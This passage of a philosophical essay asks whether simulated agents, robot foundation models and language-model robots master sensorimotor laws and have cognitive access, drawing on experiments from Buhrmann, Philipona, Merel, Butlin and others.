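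Suzuki and colleagues' replayed objects resemble this third test, although only the object was replayed and the viewer's eye movements still controlled the view of the rest of the scene. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer match, an experiment designed to test a different theory, which holds that perceivers actively sample the world to reduce their uncertainty about it. The experiment uses an illusion in which a moving pattern makes a stationary target vanish from awareness. In the active condition, participants move their eyes to where the target was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while a program moves the whole display along a path recorded from active trials, so that the eye receives the same images. In both conditions, participants press a button when the target reappears.

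The theory Robinson and colleagues are testing predicts that the target will reappear sooner when people look for it themselves. They were collecting data in Melbourne and Jena when they published the design in December 2025. A delay in the passive condition would show that active looking helps, a much weaker effect than the blindness Blackmore had in mind.

### What O'Regan and Noë could take from the experiments

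The skin and photocell studies give O'Regan the most support. People located objects in the room through nerves that normally convey touch on the back or finger. The choice of skin patch made little difference, but the laws affected what people perceived even though an engineer had set them. The depth study extends this to a surface that existed only as a computation, so O'Regan can reject the idea that laws have to come from physical objects to affect perception. The evidence that laws constitute the whole quality of an experience is weaker, because two belt wearers reported no change and there are doubts about whether substitution is visual.

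Noë could point to how much the users had to do. The camera was of little use to them until they could move it, much as restored eyes were of little use to S.B. until he learned how to use them. Most of the devices also let users perceive a physical room. In the virtual reality experiments, the objects were computed, but the participants turned them with living hands and had concerns of their own. The man who threw his head back was protecting himself from something he thought would hit him.

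None of these experiments varied whether the perceiver was alive or had a brain. They can show that a conscious person with a living body perceives in much the same way when software supplies the laws, but not that the laws would be enough for an agent that has no living body and may not be conscious. To extend the results to a simulated agent, O'Regan has to add that a brain and body matter only because they allow someone to master the laws and have access to that mastery. Both O'Regan and Noë can accept every result, but Noë would reject that addition.

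## Whether simulated agents master their sensorimotor laws

The people in these experiments could already see and handle things before the laws changed, but a simulated agent starts with no such skill. Even if simulated laws count as sensorimotor laws, O'Regan and Noë's account implies that the agent perceives nothing until it has mastered them. Researchers can test existing agents for mastery, but only after defining the term more precisely.

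### Four things a sensorimotor law can be

In *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) think the difficulty starts with the laws themselves, which differ in kind. Some of O'Regan and Noë's examples hold whatever causes the movement. The image expands whenever the head moves forward, for instance. Others depend on how the perceiver responds, as with Lenay's photocell, which reveals distance only to someone who keeps it on the light while the arm swings. Buhrmann and colleagues therefore distinguish four structures, each depending on more facts about the agent than the last.

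The sensorimotor environment contains every relation between command and input that the body and surroundings allow. In the notation of the simulated loop, it is a function

*o* = *G*(*a*),

where the command *a* varies freely, whatever the agent would actually do. The derivative ∂*o*/∂*a* gives the change in input for a small change in command when everything else stays fixed. For the ideal sponge with a stiffness of 100, *o* = *a*/100, so the derivative is 0.01 metres per newton for any agent with that finger.

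The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths the agent would take through these possibilities. The command now depends on the agent's input and internal state, so many combinations never occur. Suppose an agent presses until the force reaches 2 newtons, eases off until it can barely detect the sponge, and presses again. Nobody could deduce this rhythm from the sponge and the finger alone. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to a room, whose walls limit what people do inside but don't determine whether they exercise or lie down.

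A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern that helps with a task. An agent that has to tell soft things from hard ones could press each one until the force reaches 2 newtons and compare the depths, or press each to the same depth and compare the forces. Stroking the surface lightly could be just as regular, but it wouldn't help. Buhrmann and colleagues use this idea to replace O'Regan and Noë's puzzling "ineffectual mastery". On their account, a broken missile may fly a stable course, but it has no coordination for tracking planes.

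Finally, a sensorimotor strategy organises coordinations by some standard, such as speed or accuracy. For example, a worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day must decide whether a second squeeze is worth the time. Of the four, strategies are closest to mastery in the everyday sense, since they distinguish a practised perceiver from one who perceives slowly and with effort. Buhrmann and colleagues don't say where the standards must come from. The penalty for effort in a simulated arm's reward function could provide one, though Noë would presumably object that this standard is the engineers' rather than the agent's.

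They tested the first three notions on a simulated agent that moves around a ring and meets bell-shaped bumps. The agent has one distance sensor, and its small neural network receives only the rate at which the sensor's reading changes. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the network until the agent approached narrow bumps and avoided wide ones. The bumps varied in height and position, so no single reading could distinguish narrow bumps from wide ones.

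If *h*(*x*) is the height of a bump at distance *x* from its centre, and the agent moves with velocity *v*, its input is

*h′*(*x*)*v*.

The slope has the opposite sign on the other side of the bump, so an agent moving the opposite way there gets the same input. Buhrmann and colleagues predicted from this symmetry that if they reversed the motor signal, the agent would sort the bumps equally well but scan them from the other side, and it did.

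To explain how the agent tells the bumps apart, which the symmetry doesn't, Buhrmann and colleagues worked out which velocities the network would settle into if its input stayed constant. They found two, about 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. Because neither was zero, the agent could stay near a peak only by rocking back and forth. On a narrow bump, its changing input kept switching which velocity it tended towards, and it moved slowly towards the top. On a wide bump, one tendency dominated and the agent moved away.

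The agent has sensorimotor coordination by this standard, even though its world is a line of numbers. Buhrmann and colleagues say the task was too simple to illustrate a strategy. If mastery requires only coordination, simulated agents have had it for years, but working guided missiles also have it.

### Knowledge, skill or prediction

Hutto, who wants to drop cognitive access, similarly objected in 2005 to describing mastery as knowledge of sensorimotor laws. He thinks a perceiver only has to enact the laws, without storing and consulting rules. Others reply that only acquired knowledge can explain why a tomato seems to have a far side even when the perceiver isn't moving around it.

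Buhrmann and colleagues use their agent to defend a position close to Hutto's. Nothing in its network represents the laws, and its behaviour depends on the bump as well as on the network's connections. But the agent's present state reflects its past and inclines it towards some futures. They take mastery to be a growing sensitivity to such tendencies, shaped by experience. The simulation shows that an agent can act skilfully without a stored rule. It is weaker evidence about the tomato, because the agent only has to approach or leave a bump and doesn't need to keep track of anything hidden.

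Anil Seth proposed nearly the opposite in 2014. On his account, the brain has a model that predicts how its input would change under many possible actions, including ones the perceiver never performs. The tomato seems present because the model covers many of these possibilities. Some people with synaesthesia see a colour whenever they read a certain letter, yet the colour doesn't seem to belong to the world. Seth suggests this is because their model predicts little about how the colour would change if they moved.

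Under Seth's proposal, engineers can look for a specific part of an agent that takes a possible action and returns the expected input. The world model in the Dreamer agents is one. However, a missile with a perfect predictor would still have lost its mastery if the predictor were not connected to its fins, because the prediction has to affect what the agent perceives or does.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a proof that makes the two positions harder to separate. They showed that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a simulated door opens on 70 per cent of pushes, and the agent can choose between two goals for the next 100 pushes: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than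 *k* times. A competent agent will choose the second goal if *k* is 50 and the first if *k* is 90, switching at a value close to 70.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, and it doesn't cover agents with only one-step goals. Hutto could also say that the agent's choices show a skill, and that the person analysing them, not the agent, makes the prediction. Buhrmann and colleagues mention baseball fielders who catch high balls by moving so that certain visual relations stay constant, without predicting where the ball will land. A spectator could still work out where it will land from how the fielders run.

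### Counting the dimensions of space

O'Regan's own group used simulated bodies to study whether a learner could extract sensorimotor laws from scratch. In *Is There Something Out There?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) describe a procedure by which the brain of a simulated organism, starting with no information about how its nerves connect to its body, can find the dimension of "what the organism will call physical space". They suggest in the abstract that brains may arrive at notions such as body, object and space by trying to describe how input depends on output with few parameters.

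The procedure relies on an idea from Poincaré. If an object moves a metre away, you can restore the earlier view by walking a metre towards it. You can't restore it by walking if the object changes from red to green. Changes in position are therefore special because the perceiver's own movements can cancel them. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation*, written for a later implementation of the method, gives these steps:

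1. Keep the motor command fixed while the environment changes. Any inputs that stay the same come from sensors in the body's own joints, and the program sets them aside.
2. Keep the environment still, make small random movements, and count the independent ways in which the remaining inputs vary. Call this number *p*.
3. Keep the body still, let the environment change, and count again. Call this number *e*.
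4. Let both change, and call the number *b*.

The number of independent changes that the agent can cancel is then

*d* = *p* + *e* − *b*.

If moving the body and moving the environment never had the same effect on the input, *b* would equal *p* + *e*. When they can have the same effect, *p* + *e* counts that effect twice, so *p* + *e* − *b* is the number of effects counted twice.

The simplest organism in the Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* has two eyes on a jointed arm and three lights to look at. Each eye can shift in three directions and turn in three ways, so *p* should be 12. Each light can shift in three directions, so *e* should be 9. The input stays the same if the eyes and lights all move together as a rigid whole, which they can do in six independent ways, leaving 15 for *b*. Then 12 + 9 − 15 = 6, the number of independent ways a rigid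 object can move in ordinary space (three shifts and three turns).

The estimates are not always right. In an example run printed in that code, the program finds 10, 5 and 11, which gives 4 dimensions instead of 6. The code also describes an organism that controls its pupils in a world where the lights vary in brightness. The organism can cancel a brighter light by narrowing its pupils, which should add a seventh dimension. The method counts everything the agent can compensate for, so the count alone does not distinguish brightness from distance.

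A companion paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, applies a more robust method to a virtual rat's head. The head has two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears, and eight whiskers that stick to whatever they touch. The programmers mixed these 90 signals at random into 300 inputs, so the algorithm couldn't distinguish visual signals from auditory ones. They also mixed the motor signals, so that 300 outputs controlled 16 features of the head in an unknown way.

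The algorithm found that the inputs varied in 14 independent ways when the head moved. This was correct, because each eye's pupil and eyelids both affect only how much light gets in and so count as one way. Moving the nine lights in three directions gave 27, and moving the head and lights together gave 35. The result was again 14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

The algorithm could also compute commands for six independent rigid movements of the whole head, whereas random commands moved the head, eyes and eyelids in unrelated directions. It couldn't yet separate translations from rotations. Philipona and colleagues hoped that a later version would also pick out objects.

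The earlier simulation had required unrealistic accuracy, and *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) shows how serious this problem can be. Its simulated head could turn but not shift, and it faced three lights on a sphere, so the correct number of dimensions was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. The linear method performed well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, but became less reliable as the movements grew. No animal or robot explores a room with such tiny movements. Larger movements make the relation between command and input nonlinear, so Laflaquière and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates nonlinearity and adjusts the agent's movements to gather more evenly spread data.

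### A notion of space without physical space

Terekhov and O'Regan (2013), in *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, ask what an agent would need to form the notion of a displacement. Their simplest agent has one light sensor, which a muscle slides inside its body. The agent registers the light and a signal from the muscle, but has no measure of position. It learns which light reading goes with which muscle signal by scanning.

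When the surroundings shift, those pairings stop holding. But the agent can find readings that occur both before and after the shift, and pair the old muscle signal for each reading with the new one. If the muscle signal measured distance exactly and everything moved three units to the right, what the sensor detected at 5 would now be at 8, and what it detected at 6 would be at 9. A real muscle signal would distort these numbers, but the pairing rule would still be the same for every scene that shifted by that amount. The agent could therefore recognise the same displacement in entirely different surroundings.

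Terekhov and O'Regan then simulated a two-dimensional version with nine light sensors on a sliding retina. After learning 8,281 such rules, the agent could match the displacement of a circle with the same displacement of a square, a triangle or a star. It could distinguish its own jump from one during which the circle also stretched, and treat different routes to one place as equivalent. What it learned depended on its body; because its retina couldn't turn, it would classify position as spatial but not orientation.

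Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that a notion of space requires only "the presence of sensorimotor invariants". An agent in a different physical universe would develop the same notion if its regularities were the same, and in one of their examples an agent in a world of sounds learns displacements in pitch. They allow that there may be no physical space. So O'Regan thinks, at least for space, that the regularity is enough, whatever produces it. Extending this from another physical universe to a physics engine is still an inference, but the agents used to demonstrate it were simulated.

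This doesn't show that he thought those agents perceived anything. He and his colleagues used simulations to test whether a method works, and they drew conclusions about how biological brains might form a notion of space. But a simulated system can really extract a regularity, just as it can really add, and the algorithm did recover the number six from its inputs. The experiments therefore support the claim that simulated agents can learn sensorimotor laws.

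These simulations are less relevant to mastery as a skill, because the agents mostly moved at random and had nothing to accomplish. In Buhrmann and colleagues' terms, the agents explored a sensorimotor environment without developing coordinations. Even the virtual rat, which could move its head rigidly, had no use for doing so.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, connect this research with the predictive account of mastery. They trained a network to predict an agent's next sensory input from its current input and its current and next motor states. Training minimised the average squared error

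|*õ′* − *o′*|²,

where *õ′* is the predicted input and *o′* the actual one. Nothing in the training rewarded the network for representing space. But suppose two arm postures always put the sensor in the same place. A network that represents both in the same way can apply whatever it learns in one posture to the other, so prediction gives it a reason to organise movements spatially.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz expected the network to learn different things about space depending on when the agent's surroundings moved. If the surroundings moved during each of the agent's movements, the network should learn nothing about space. If they stayed still, it should learn which sensor positions are next to each other. If they moved only between the agent's movements, it should also learn relative distances. The researchers report that a naive agent can capture both adjacency and relative distance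 without supervision. But *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) suggests that an explicit representation of the agent's position is useful to an algorithmic agent, as opposed to one that consists of a distributed neural network. Hutto could accept the neural network agent more easily.

### The virtual rodent and the embodiment indicator

Reinforcement learning produced agents that could perform tasks. In 2019 Josh Merel and colleagues described a virtual rodent, a rat-like body in MuJoCo with 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and touch sensors in its paws. They trained it to jump over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with a set interval between the taps. These tasks required kinds of coordination that the randomly moving agents had lacked. Merel and colleagues then analysed the rodent's network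 with methods that neuroscientists use on animals.

In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues recorded real rats moving freely and trained networks to make a later virtual rodent copy the movements. The networks had to compute which command would produce a desired change, which is a sensorimotor law in reverse. For the ideal sponge, the forward law gives the depth from the force, *o* = *a*/*k*, and the reverse gives the force needed for a desired depth, *a* = *ko*. Activity in these networks predicted activity in two movement-related areas of the rats' brains better than any measured feature of the rats' movements did. This suggests that the networks solved the control problem somewhat as the rats did, but the recordings specified where to move, so the virtual rodent wasn't exploring to find anything out.

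Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues discussed Merel's rodent in their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They listed properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness and asked whether AI systems have them. One is embodiment, which a system has if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control.

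This definition doesn't mention a living body or a physical robot. It rests partly on the idea that a system needs a model of the effects of its own movements to distinguish them from other changes in the world. Butlin and colleagues also assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Someone who thinks that a mind requires a living body could therefore accept that a simulated agent has this property but deny that it is evidence of consciousness.

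They compared the rodent with PaLM-E, a Google language model that plans actions for physical robots, and AdA, a DeepMind agent that controls an avatar in a three-dimensional virtual world and adapts quickly to new tasks. They thought AdA might be the most likely of the three to be embodied in their sense, even though PaLM-E works with physical robots and the rodent has a more complicated body. Their criterion was whether a system had learned a model of the effects of its actions, which success at a task doesn't guarantee. An updated account, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, uses such indicators to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, so no single indicator is enough to decide the matter.

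The indicator is closer to Seth's view of mastery than to Hutto's. Buhrmann and colleagues' agent would probably fail it, because they deny that anything inside the agent represents the laws, but the agent would still have coordination. If Hutto is right, the indicator will miss some perceivers.

### Robot foundation models

Robot foundation models are large networks trained on recordings from many robots, often after training on text and images from the web. OpenVLA, released in 2024, learned from about 970,000 recorded demonstrations. It receives the current image and an instruction such as "put the sponge in the sink" and produces a movement. It was trained to match the demonstrators' actions, not to predict what the camera would show next. It could still have learned something about the effects of its movements, but we can't infer that from how it was trained.

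In 2025 Senyu Fei and colleagues tested several models of this general kind in LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks with altered conditions. Models that had succeeded about 95 per cent of the time fell below 30 per cent after modest changes to features such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position. In LIBERO-PRO, another 2025 test, some models kept making grasping movements after researchers had replaced the target with an irrelevant object.

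Moving the camera changes apparatus-related laws, so these failures suggest that the models had learned which movements go with which pictures. But an unfamiliar viewpoint could also have prevented a model from recognising the sponge, which would make the failure weaker evidence about its understanding of movement. The grasping at irrelevant objects is harder to explain this way.

Other systems predict before they act. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, first learned from video without action labels. Its developers then trained a second part on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a scene would change after a given arm movement. To pick something up, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements, chooses the sequence whose result is closest to a goal image, makes the first movement, and plans again. It controlled physical arms in two laboratories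 where its developers had collected no training data. Its predictions directly determine its actions, as the embodiment indicator requires. However, the system was sensitive to the camera's position, and its developers tried several positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

An agent can also learn to predict without a separate component for prediction. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated agent that had no built-in world model and played Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They found patterns in its network that encoded where it was going to push each box, and when they changed these patterns, the agent acted on the altered plan. The agent therefore predicts some effects of its actions and uses the predictions, although it sees the whole board from above and hardly has a body. Together these cases suggest that a description of a network's design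 isn't enough to tell whether it has a predictive model.

### Telling mastery from habit

An agent's habits can fit its sensorimotor laws closely without the agent having mastered those laws. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* describes a robot model whose habits maintain themselves. The visual and auditory versions of the robot formed different families of habits, because different laws allow different patterns to persist. The laws shaped the habits, but that alone doesn't show that either robot could cope if the laws changed.

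One test for mastery is to change a law during a task without changing the current input. For example, an engineer could halve the sponge's stiffness just before the agent presses it. An agent with only a fixed habit would keep pressing as before, while one that had mastered the law would adjust its next press, as agents trained on randomised physics can. It might not need to predict anything to adjust, since the bump agent also responds to how its input changes.

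A more drastic change would resemble reversing goggles. In 2000 Di Paolo simulated agents that had evolved to approach lights, and then swapped their left and right sensors. At first the agents went the wrong way. Some recovered after a long time, although they hadn't evolved to cope with the swap, because their networks changed their own connections whenever activity left a certain range. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* proposes Piaget's account of learning, which also emphasises recovery from disturbance, as the theory of learning that sensorimotor theory lacks. But failure to recover wouldn't prove that an agent never had mastery. Expert drivers would crash if someone reversed the steering, and O'Regan and Noë tie mastery to a habitual setting.

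Giving an agent an unfamiliar body tests whether it can find out what its commands do. The virtual rodent, for example, could be given one shorter leg, or have two of its motor signals swapped. An agent that made a few small test movements before jumping a gap would provide better evidence of this ability than one that jumped and fell. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a physical four-legged robot that chose test movements to help it decide between rival models of its own body. After losing part of a leg, it worked out a new way of walking. An agent trained on thousands of random bodies might pass the test by recognising which of them it had, so the new body should lie outside the range it trained on.

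Engineers can also remove the predictive part and see what changes. Without its predictor, V-JEPA 2 would have no way to choose between movements. Other agents learn to predict only because it helps shape the network during training, and engineers can delete the predictor afterward without affecting the agent's behavior. Such an agent has a model of its effects but doesn't use it. Removing any large part of a network may damage it, however, so a fair test would compare the result with removing an equally large part unrelated to prediction. Hutto would predict that some agents keep their skill after losing every predictive part that anyone can find. If they also adjusted to changed laws and new bodies, it would be hard to justify denying them mastery.

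### Whether such an agent also has access

An agent that passed all these tests would still have to meet O'Regan's condition of cognitive access. The virtual rodent can jump a gap, but it has no wider thinking in which to use the fact that it is jumping. The same is true of the bump agent and of the Sokoban player, though it does plan. Di Paolo's agents can adapt to swapped sensors, but they can't set that problem aside and think about something else.

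Systems that combine a controller with a language model are better candidates. In September 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5, in which one model reasons about a task and plans it while another turns the plan into movements. The second model can also write out its reasoning before it acts. Such a system could discuss the sponge, the water and the number of plates left. But its remarks might show no more access than the dishwashing robot's automatic message, since a language model trained on text about sponges can call one soft without the robot squeezing it.

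A better test would use a simulated sponge that looks soft but is as hard as a plate. The language model should report that the sponge is harder than it looks, that the evidence came from the gripper and not the camera, and that its own pressing produced that evidence. It should then use this information to choose a response it hasn't practised, such as looking for another sponge. Engineers could then change the controller's internal signal for softness without changing the images. If the report stayed the same, the language model would have no access to what the controller was doing.

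Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a related test on language models in 2025. He inserted the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model's network and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. This is some evidence that a network can report on its own states, though not reliably. Those states, however, had nothing to do with moving a body. Even a robot that passed the sponge test every time would show access to only one law, whereas O'Regan also requires the self and the wider fringe of awareness.
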